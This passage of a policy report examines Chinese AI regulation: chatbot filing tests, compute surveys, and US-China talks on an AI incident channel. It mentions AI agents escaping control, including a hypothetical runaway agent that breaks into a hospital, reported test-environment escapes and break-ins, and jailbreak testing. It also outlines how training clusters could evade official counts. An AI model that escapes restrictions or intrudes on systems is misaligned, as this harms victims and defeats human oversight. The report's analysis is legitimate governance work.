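Suppose the Hangzhou company wants to open a new chatbot to the public. It first has to work out which procedure applies. Rules on algorithms and rules on generative AI each have their own filing, which the law firm Haldanes calls a dual-track system. Under the generative AI rules, the company only has to register with the provincial internet regulator if the chatbot calls someone else's model that has already passed. If the chatbot runs on the company's own model, the company needs a full filing.

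The company then runs the tests itself, or pays someone else to, and writes up the results. The tests come from a document that TC260, the CAC's standards committee, published in February 2024. It became a national standard in 2025, and although it is officially only "recommended", regulators expect applicants to meet it. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

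The 2024 version set these pass marks:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
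| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test is there because a company could otherwise pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive.

Next, the company sends Zhejiang's internet regulator the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its instructions to data labelers. The regulator reviews the papers and tries the chatbot. If satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which does its own review and issues a filing number. The company must display the model's name and filing number in its product.

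Judging chatbots by an average score works better for political content than for catastrophic risk. Regulators can tolerate a chatbot that occasionally gets a question about company law wrong, but a single correct answer about how to make a pathogen more contagious could be disastrous. TC260 required a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with as few as 20 on some of the less political risks. A random draw of 1,000 would include about ten questions on one of those risks, and a model that failed all ten could still score 99% overall.

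Companies do wait for approval. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public only at the end of August 2023, more than five months after first demonstrating it. Apple removed over a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the measures took effect. By 4 September, eleven companies had reportedly received approval.

The number of approved services has since grown quickly. The CAC had approved 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). It approved another 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally (CAC [国家网信办], *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

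The notice gives no figure for failed applications, so outsiders can't tell how hard the test is. It records 133 new filings in September and October but only one change to an existing filing. Developers update their models often, so unless they file each version as a new service, they probably release many updates without another full review.

### Local governments as coaches

Provincial regulators belong to governments that usually want applicants to succeed. The Beijing Municipal Government, for example, advertises its filings as an economic achievement. In January 2026, its *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) claimed more than 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total. The city also offers applicants one-on-one guidance and has cut the average wait to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

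Other cities are competing for the same companies. In July 2026 alone, Hangzhou and Xiamen drafted regulations to promote their AI industries and Wuhan proposed measures to support AI agents, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

Coaching can help an applicant fix a real fault, but an office that has spent weeks helping a company prepare has a reason to pass it, especially if the city will count the result as a success. Fisman and colleagues found a similar conflict of interest among the companies that ran air monitors. The CAC's second review limits this risk for full filings. Local registrations don't get a second review, though they depend on a model the CAC has already approved.

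### What enforcement figures can show

In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against AI misuse. Its targets included services that had skipped filing and apps that digitally undress people in photographs. In the first phase, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. The first phase of another campaign in 2026 reached more than 14,000 products and 6 million pieces of content, Merits & Tree reported.

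The growth in these numbers is hard to interpret because officials may have worked harder, people may have made far more illegal content, and the two campaigns had different targets. In 2026 the CAC acted against over six times as many products as it and the provinces had approved or registered by that October. Many of those products may not have needed approval, but the figures suggest that there are many small apps that regulators find only when they search for them.

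Labelling shows a similar split between big companies and everyone else. Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to include hidden data in the file identifying it as synthetic, and to carry a visible label where it might mislead people. Large AI services can add both automatically, but users can crop out the visible label, and copying or converting the file may erase the hidden data. Platforms are supposed to look for the hidden data and warn viewers.

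Officials were still finding violations at the end of 2025. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes CAC action against missing labels and against people using AI to impersonate celebrities in sales broadcasts, as well as a separate enforcement drive in Shanghai. The CAC has announced how much content it removed, but we can't tell from that what share of AI content carries a label. To estimate the share, someone would have to take a random sample of content from the platforms and identify the unlabelled AI content in it.

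The authorities also control leading developers in ways that appear in no AI regulation. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Zhejiang's authorities reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed over their passports because they might know state secrets. Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a shift towards treating AI as a national security matter. If these reports are right, a provincial government can intervene quickly in a frontier developer when the leadership cares. These measures were meant to protect secrets, so they don't show that inspectors know what DeepSeek's unreleased models can do.

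### Rules for frontier risk

The CAC's safety frameworks are quite blunt about the dangers of advanced AI. The 2024 version said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the danger to human survival.

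The framework grades risks by where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, but it is guidance, so a company that ignores the grades breaks no law. It would become binding only through a regulation or a standard that regulators enforce.

Some of the standards work still focuses on ordinary chatbot problems. In July 2026 a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies to build a new safety benchmark. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, it would score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and would cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard has the same number of risks and categories. If the lists are similar, the benchmark would add better tests for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) but no test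 of whether a model can help build a weapon.

An early version of the filing standard told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malicious software or biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies went further with guidelines on AI agents, which require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say users should keep the final decision. These abilities are close to what the Hangzhou company would need when its agent escapes. But the guidelines only set out expectations and do not make the company pass a test before it runs the agent.

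By late 2026, no published Chinese rule required a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before training it further or using it in-house. The rules also didn't require a special safety test before a company published a model's weights.

Chinese leaders have recently had more reason to worry about the risks from Chinese models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet when the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI risks in September, he singled out American models as a threat to China's infrastructure. That concern could lead Beijing to build stronger defences without testing Chinese models any more strictly.

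### What Chinese companies have promised

Around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model, sixteen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, announced safety commitments much like those international companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, look for severe risks by attacking their own models, and be open about what frontier models can do.

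There is little independent evidence on whether they did so. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu an F in its AI Safety Index. The highest grade for any company was a C+. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so it can't distinguish a company that does no safety work from one that doesn't disclose it. It also did not specifically grade the Chinese commitments.

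In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a department that promotes American AI, but anyone could download R1 and repeat the test. The same month, DeepSeek published its own safety tests with a paper on R1 in *Nature*, eight months after releasing the model. This was a step towards the openness it had promised, but it came too late to affect the decision to release.

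### Could filing become a safety check?

Optimists can point to a procedure that already works. Companies know how to file, the CAC has staff who test models, and the leading developers have accepted that they need permission to open a service to the public. Sheehan describes the algorithm registry as a reusable tool that makes each later regulation easier to build. The CAC has been reusing it. By autumn 2026, the agency was approving AI that runs on phones and had approved a service under rules on human-like companions, which took effect only that July. TC260 could add questions about pathogens and cyberattacks to the standard without waiting for an AI law.

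The sceptical case is that filing leaves gaps, including models that companies use only in-house. A developer could train a model that writes better AI code than its engineers and use it to build the next model without asking anyone. Regulators would not see either model until months later, when it was released as a product.

Filing also does little to control models whose weights are published. A Chinese chatbot can pass partly because its operator blocks certain keywords and filters the answers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters and can retrain it to stop refusing. The American test of R1 used downloaded weights, so it measured behaviour that testing DeepSeek's own filtered app would not have revealed. Beijing has reasons to leave open models alone, because they have helped Chinese companies win users abroad. Open models can also help defend against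 cyberattacks. After OpenAI agents broke into the American company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a Chinese open model because more restricted American ones were less useful.

The CAC's focus on political content also affects how much it worries about rare failures. Singer and Sheehan suggest that Beijing has relaxed a little because a chatbot's bad answer reaches only one user, while a social media post can spread. That reasoning is sensible for a remark about Tiananmen, but a single user could do serious harm with working instructions for making a nerve agent.

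The sceptics' description of filing as it stood in late 2026 is the more accurate one, but most of the weaknesses they identify come from choices Beijing could change. The easiest change would be to add dangerous capabilities to the tests, which the CAC could probably do with help from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The CAC would also have to replace the average pass mark with a rule that a single serious failure blocks a launch.

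It would be harder to require testing before in-house use or the release of weights, because the CAC would need a new legal basis. The AI law might provide one, if the standards for AI's "whole life cycle" that Wang promised cover training. Otherwise the CAC would have to amend the 2023 measures, probably with the consent of the agencies that signed the exemption for in-house models.

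## What Beijing knows about computing power in the provinces

To stop a company from training a dangerous model, regulators would first have to know who has enough chips to train one. Beijing has been trying to count the country's computing power since at least the end of 2024, mainly because it was worried about waste. Its records have improved quickly, but they cover buildings and chips rather than training runs, and they rely heavily on what owners report.

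### From glut to shortage

The building boom began in 2022, when Beijing launched the "East Data, West Computing" project to move computing work to western regions with plenty of land and renewable power. The project has eight national hubs and ten data centre clusters, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). In 2023 six central bodies, including MIIT, issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set yearly targets. Local governments added subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks. Shaanxi, which Beijing had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

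As early as April 2024, Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, warned that many places were building data centres to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of demand, according to The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024). In a plan for greener data centres, the central government told cities with less than half their racks filled not to plan large new centres.

Building continued anyway, and Reuters found in procurement documents that state investment in these centres rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025). By June 2025 MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. Four people told Reuters that only 20 to 30% of capacity was in use. More than 100 projects had fallen through in eighteen months, compared with 11 in 2023.

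The 20 to 30% figure is an estimate by unnamed insiders. It isn't comparable to the official 60% goal cited by The Strategist, because the 2024 plan's 60% target is for the share of racks with equipment in them, and that equipment can include chips that nobody is using.

Xi complained in July 2025 that local governments always proposed the same few projects, such as AI, computing power and electric cars. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

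A year later, all 31 provincial-level governments still listed AI as a priority industry, and 28 listed semiconductors, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). This is weak evidence of defiance, because Beijing also tells provinces to spread AI in its AI Plus plan. But construction continued after the rebuke. Chen (2026) reported in *Backlash vs boom* that Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, was to get a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island, and that Jiashan, a little-known county in Zhejiang, had opened the first half of a centre meant for training AI models.

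By then some companies were short of chips. Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told China Securities Journal (2026) in June that the company did not have enough computing power. It had invested less than planned in 2025, mainly because it could not buy enough processors. The credit-rating firm Dagong described temporary shortages alongside long-term idle capacity. The two can coexist because many centres are far from their customers or hold a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips that don't work well together.

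Beijing's messages to the provinces have been mixed too. In May 2026 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centres to speed up construction, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). In June the NDRC promised to build the national computing power network faster and said market forces would be decisive, according to Zhang's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). Local officials who want a data centre can cite both as support. But in July Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) described rumours that the NDRC and MIIT had limited the kinds of data centre local governments could build.

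### Attempts at a count

In January 2025 Shanghai gave companies a week to enter their computing centres in a national register or update their entries. The order came from MIIT and applied to every centre with more than 100 "standard racks" of 2.5 kilowatts each, or 250 kilowatts in total, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025).

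Three months later, in April, the same commission asked companies again, this time on behalf of the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration. The notice covered centres that were running, under construction or planned. The commission asked how many chips each centre had and what share were Chinese. Companies had five days to fill in the forms and deliver them on paper and on a USB stick. The commission held companies responsible for the accuracy of their answers and said it would trace bad data.

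This second survey was part of a nationwide assessment, which the NDRC also used to slow the boom. Reuters reported that the NDRC had tightened its scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted new projects to have a buyer for their computing power. The NDRC probably did not have a reliable list of data centres, since it sent out new forms so soon after MIIT's.

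MIIT has since tried to reduce its dependence on forms. In January 2026 it ordered automated monitoring of computing power in all 31 provincial-level regions and at key companies by the end of the year, with checks on data quality, according to state television. These monitors may be as unreliable as the power plants' automatic pollution monitors, because the data would probably come from systems the owners run.

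Beijing is also building a national marketplace where companies can rent out spare computing power. It linked the platforms of ten provinces in August 2025, and all 31 were due to join by 2028, according to Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. Xinhua's Korean service reported that by September 2026 the marketplace already connected all 31 and had more than 200 suppliers. The official design for its local nodes includes a system that monitors activity in real time, from the hardware up to the applications.

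That kind of monitoring could in principle help enforce a limit on training, but only for chips inside the network. MIIT's plan to link computing power covers "public" capacity, meaning capacity offered to others. Shanghai's data bureau invites suppliers to apply to join and asks those it accepts to report what they have. A developer that keeps its chips for its own models has little reason to apply.

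Even the public part was far from unified at the start of 2026. CAICT wrote in a January report that users still struggled to find computing power, move work to it and use it well. Telecoms operators, provinces and others had built separate networks, which CAICT sorted into industry "strips" and regional "blocks". The Chinese terms, *tiao* and *kuai*, also describe the two lines of authority over local officials.

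### Reasons to report too much or too little

Local governments gain from announcing as much capacity as possible, partly because officials' promotions depend on growth targets. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, advertises 125,000 petaflops and aims to become a "world computing valley", according to Lian (2026). (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, about what one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can do.) The city spends 128 million yuan a year on the industry, including vouchers for computing power, and has set up an investment fund of 3 billion yuan. The same officials would be reluctant to report that many of the machines were idle or had never arrived.

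An agreement that limited compute would reverse this incentive. A city that had exaggerated its computing capacity to attract investors would want to report a low figure so that its companies could keep training AI models. The records Beijing compiled to prevent waste would therefore become less reliable just when it began to use them for enforcement, unless it had checked them beforehand.

The owners of the hardware have their own interests. Beijing can give orders to the three state telecoms operators through their Party committees and its power to appoint their managers, but many centres belong to private cloud companies or local state firms. One company may own a building, another the servers inside it, and a third may rent the servers for a few weeks. The headings in the April 2025 survey included investment, chips, racks and energy use, but not the names of customers or what they were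 training. The survey could therefore help Beijing find a cluster, but not identify who was using it.

### Chips that may not appear on any list

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but some have reached Chinese buyers. Their owners have good reason to keep them off official lists, because if a list leaked, American prosecutors could trace the suppliers and the owners might face sanctions. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips gives them another reason. According to The Strategist, China began in November 2025 to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips. An owner who wanted the discount might leave foreign chips out of a report or count them as Chinese.

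Nobody knows how many smuggled chips there are in China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between ten thousand and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is huge because they had to infer it from court cases, press reports and sellers' claims. If all 140,000 were as powerful as an H100, they would provide roughly 140 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). China's official total for AI computing was 788 exaflops in June 2025 and 2,185 a year later. The smuggled chips could therefore matter a good deal, but they are probably a shrinking share of China's AI computing power.

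Some of these chips may already be in the official total. Chinese law does not require buyers to obey American export controls, so an owner might be willing to tell Beijing about the chips in confidence. The April 2025 notice forbade anyone to leak or sell the survey data, which would make such disclosure easier. Beijing may therefore know about many chips that it would refuse to show to foreigners.

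Computing power abroad is a clearer gap in what Beijing knows. The April survey covered facilities built in Shanghai, so a Shanghai company that rented thousands of chips in Malaysia would not have had to report them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. Beijing could demand to see the rental contracts, though a foreign subsidiary might have signed them. The American restrictions proposed in November 2026 might shrink this gap by cutting off the rentals, or might push some of them to less visible suppliers.

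### What is hard to hide

A big cluster is much easier to find than a small one. A CAICT report from November 2025 says training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need around 13 megawatts before cooling.

An owner can't set up a 13-megawatt site without dealing with planners and a power company. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) published a list of planned data centres that gives the applicant, address, number of racks and design power of each, including a China Unicom project of 18 megawatts. If Beijing wanted to know whether such a site was really idle, it could ask for the electricity bills.

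Most of China buys its electricity from two grid companies owned by the central government. But the regional government owns the grid company that serves Hohhot, where much of the new computing capacity is. Some data centres also get power directly from wind and solar farms, and one of China Mobile's in Ningxia began doing so in May 2026. Inspectors would therefore need the generators' records as well as the grid companies'.

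National electricity totals are a poor check on the count, and a meter reading from a single site is much harder to dispute. China Electronics News (2026) reported that computing facilities used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, after growth of more than 10% a year since 2020, which implies at most about 106 terawatt-hours in 2020. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* cites a 2021 China Daily report on the State Council's website that put the 2020 figure at 200 terawatt-hours. The two reports may define a data centre differently.

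The largest sites are also concentrated in a few places and mostly belong to well-known companies. Xinhua reported that 20 of China's 30 biggest private computing companies had operations in Inner Mongolia. The cluster at Zhongwei, in Ningxia, has ten large parks, and Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Meituan and ByteDance all have data operations there. A team from Beijing could visit all ten in a couple of weeks.

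Smaller centres will probably get some visits too. MIIT wants local energy inspectors to cover every computing company in 2026 and 2027, according to China Electronics News. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) applies one set of checks to facilities above 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts. These inspectors look for wasted electricity, but they could also count chips if instructed to.

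The thresholds give a rough idea of what Beijing could account for. The chip numbers below assume H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each.

| Cluster | Power before cooling | What Beijing should have | How it could be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 190 chips | Under 250 kW | Often nothing, as MIIT's register starts above this size | No need to hide |
| 190 to 1,500 chips | 250 kW to 2 MW | An entry that the owner filled in | A false entry, or none |
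| 1,500 to 10,000 chips | 2 to 13 MW | An entry and, in Shanghai at least, energy inspections | Inside a larger data centre that does ordinary work |
| Over 10,000 chips | Over 13 MW | Planning and electricity records, usually a well-known owner | With difficulty, unless local officials or the military protect it |

Beijing could probably account for nearly all civilian clusters of 10,000 chips or more in China within a few months of making it a priority. It could probably find most of those with more than 1,500 chips, but it would make many mistakes about how many chips they hold and who is using them. For smaller clusters, it would mostly have to rely on what their owners report.

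A company doesn't always need 10,000 chips to train a strong model. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model, one of the best in the world at the time, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months. That cluster would have drawn less than 3 megawatts. Frontier developers have since moved to far larger clusters, but better methods also let them do more with each chip. In a few years, a site too small to attract attention today could be large enough to train a dangerous model.

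Companies can also combine computing power from several sites. Fang Lei of Jiuzhang, which sells computing power, told China Securities Journal that faster networks let a developer rent from two suppliers in different places and use both together. Annual fees that could once exceed a million yuan have dropped to 200,000 or 300,000. Training one large model this way is still harder than in a single building, but five clusters of 2,000 chips might appear in the register as five unremarkable data centres in five provinces. To recognise that the clusters were being used together, officials would need to see the network traffic or the developer's rental contracts, and they have not requested either in the surveys.

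## The official talks of 2024 to 2026

Chinese and American officials have discussed AI chips many times since 2024, but they have mostly argued over which chips China may buy, rather than discussing how either government might count those already in use. They have talked much less about the dangers of AI. Between May 2024 and November 2026, the two governments are known to have held one meeting dedicated to AI, one exchange about it during trade negotiations, and four summits that led to some statement about AI.

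### Geneva and Lima

Xi and Joe Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese delegation. That department manages relations with the United States, while the ministry's AI specialists work in the Department of Arms Control. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the US delegation and sent officials who worked on AI and other sensitive technologies.

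Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had used talks on climate change. If so, the comparison is a little worrying, because Beijing suspended climate talks in August 2022 over an unrelated dispute, the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives.

The two governments issued separate accounts of the Geneva talks rather than a joint statement. In their accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, while the Americans spoke more loosely of building a global consensus. Six Chinese bodies had managed to agree on a delegation and a position, so divided authority did not prevent the talks. The two sides later agreed to a second round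 but did not hold it while Biden was president.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's account included the same commitment. This is still the firmest result of the talks because both governments published it.

The aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with producing the Lima statement. The meeting may have helped, but none of the six Chinese bodies there belonged to the armed forces, so Xi and his generals presumably made the decision elsewhere.

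### The restart in 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with little interest in AI safety talks, and the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May that year. On 19 May, a foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement did not give the topics or name a Chinese agency to lead the talks.

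At that point the White House had made no formal announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but that he wanted some. A Chinese official reading these interviews could not have been sure what Washington was offering.

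Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first exchange came about four months after the summit. Neither government explained the delay. Chinese ministries may have been arguing over who would lead, though the public evidence doesn't show whether they were. The foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, and a trade negotiator conducted it in September.

That exchange took place in New York between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported it on 21 September. AI was on the agenda of the eighth round of trade consultations, along with tariffs, new boards for trade and investment, and a longer trade truce. A commerce ministry spokesman, quoted by China Central Television, did not disclose what either man had said about AI. The commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI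 dialogue only under the trade mechanism, since the foreign ministry had already held one in Geneva.

### One agreement in two versions

Less than a week after New York, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The American text, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), differs from the Chinese version in several small ways.

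*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House announcement that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence". If Xi did accept Trump's preferred term, it seems that Xinhua, the state news agency, was not told to use it. The White House fact sheet also describes the dialogue as already established and promises the next exchange by November, while Xinhua reports an agreement to establish it, with the next round in November.

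These differences probably don't matter much, but they show that the governments had not negotiated a single text. Neither version defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

The more serious disagreement is over the role of other countries. On 2 October 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, based partly on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It listed three subjects for the November talks: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report, and how to give more countries a voice. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had just ruled out most of the third, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Washington had also asked the G20, the group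 of large economies, not to govern AI.

The same Chinese negotiator blamed a shortage of time for the lack of detail in September. That may be right, since the Americans had proposed the alert system only days before the summit, though it could also be a polite way to describe a dispute among ministries.

### Shenzhen and the November session

Relations were tense in the week of the next summit. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its chip restrictions. The same day, China's foreign ministry criticised "exclusive" groupings when a reporter asked about a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China News Service reported.

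Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark was friendly, but an assurance that depends on both men staying in power is a poor basis for an arrangement that has to outlast Trump's presidency.

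The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI and described it in two ways. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions". In the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human, AsiaOne reported. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck on its own would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

The Chinese account of the meeting leaves out military decisions, so it doesn't show which version Xi accepted. The Lima statement covered fewer decisions, but both governments published it. If Washington accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, it would have no Chinese text to cite.

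It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent promised that it would "advance" the dialogue and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release. His remarks afterwards, as reported by AsiaOne, covered the military understanding, chips and trade but did not mention a separate session. On 24 November Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The governments may have postponed it, held it quietly, or decided that the leaders' conversation was enough. No list of delegates is available to show which Chinese agencies, if any, took part.

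The military understanding was also no clearer by 28 November, when Udinmwen wrote about it. The leaders' next planned meeting was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### From the foreign ministry to the trade team

Since the Geneva talks, responsibility for China's side of the AI talks has passed from the foreign ministry's North American department to He Lifeng, a vice-premier. The most obvious gain is in rank, since He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and can call ministers, while the head of the department has to write to them. A promise from He Lifeng is also more likely to have Xi's approval already.

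The trade team also meets often. It had held eight rounds of consultations by September 2026, while the Geneva dialogue met once and then lapsed. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the new emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an attempt to make stability last (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). If AI officials from both countries joined the trade team's regular meetings, they could get to know each other without waiting for a summit.

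But the AI dialogue now depends on the trade relationship. The Chinese side has promised to discuss follow-up work within the trade consultations, Global Times reported. Those consultations could stop if the trade truce collapses, and the AI dialogue could stop with them because it would have no obvious host. The leaders extended the truce in September, but only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng.

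AI may also get less attention than other issues. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the two governments may want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and that AI and chip controls were more contentious. A negotiator with two days to settle a list of tariffs could reasonably put off defining an AI incident until the next meeting.

The move also takes expertise out of the talks. The CAC, MIIT and the science ministry all had people in Geneva. The commerce ministry's account of the New York talks mentions only the two leads and their economic and trade teams. The CAC may have advised He beforehand, but a trade official explaining how Chinese laboratories test for loss of control would probably have to consult colleagues at home before answering most American questions.

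Beijing could keep the advantages of He's rank by giving the CAC a working group under him. By early December, neither government had announced such a group.

### Sending a warning

The incident channel is the first part of these talks that would require Chinese agencies to do something regularly. Suppose the Hangzhou company's runaway agent gets into the computers of an American hospital. The company notices and reports it as a major cybersecurity incident, and the report reaches the CAC in Beijing about five hours later.

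| Step | Who might do it in China | What is publicly settled |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident | The company, a victim or the police | Reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents only |
| Decide whether it falls under the agreement | The CAC, perhaps with the Ministry of State Security | No published definition of an incident |
| Approve a message to Washington | He Lifeng, Cai Qi or another senior leader | Nothing |
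| Send it | The commerce ministry, the foreign ministry or CNCERT/CC | Nothing |
| Answer American questions | The company and a testing body, through whoever sent the message | Nothing |

The state television account's list for November included what to report, how fast, what information to share, and what to do if a side doesn't comply. That is most of what a duty officer in Beijing would need to know. Sputnik reported that on 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the governments were building.

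Approval looks like the slowest step. After the balloon incident in 2023, China's foreign ministry took more than 24 hours to give the American embassy an explanation. If an AI warning took as long to clear, Washington would learn about the hospital roughly 29 hours after the company noticed the escape, and the hospital would almost certainly have found out by then.

Leaders could shorten the delay by approving certain messages in advance. For example, CNCERT/CC, the emergency-response centre, could have standing permission to tell an American counterpart that an agent of Chinese origin is active on American networks and to share the technical details needed to block it. The centre could seek approval later to share the company's name and the model's abilities. The Ministry of State Security might accept this more easily than full disclosure, since the Americans would soon see the agent anyway.

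Who sends a message also affects how Americans read it. A warning from the commerce ministry during a tariff dispute might look like a bargaining move, while one from an emergency-response centre would look routine. He Lifeng's team is well placed to negotiate the channel, but that's a weak reason to have it run the channel around the clock.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a more cautious proposal from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Under "selective sharing", each side would start with limited information and discuss incidents that are already public. For example, the two governments could compare what they know about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, or about Kimi K3 escaping its restrictions at the British institute. Hardly any Chinese agency would need to reveal a secret. But discussing old public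 cases wouldn't commit either government to sending an urgent warning about a new one.

The Chinese security services also have something to gain from sending a prompt message. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If the hospital's patients died and Beijing stayed silent, Americans might well conclude that China had sent the agent. A prompt message would be better than an explanation sent after the Americans had accused Beijing, though it would not prove that China wasn't responsible.

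### What Chinese experts want from the dialogue

aisafetychina summarised the views that several Chinese experts, including Xiao, published around the May summit. Xiao called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow work on shared risks, including joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency. Such an exercise could reveal that officials in Beijing and Washington don't know who is supposed to approve a message.

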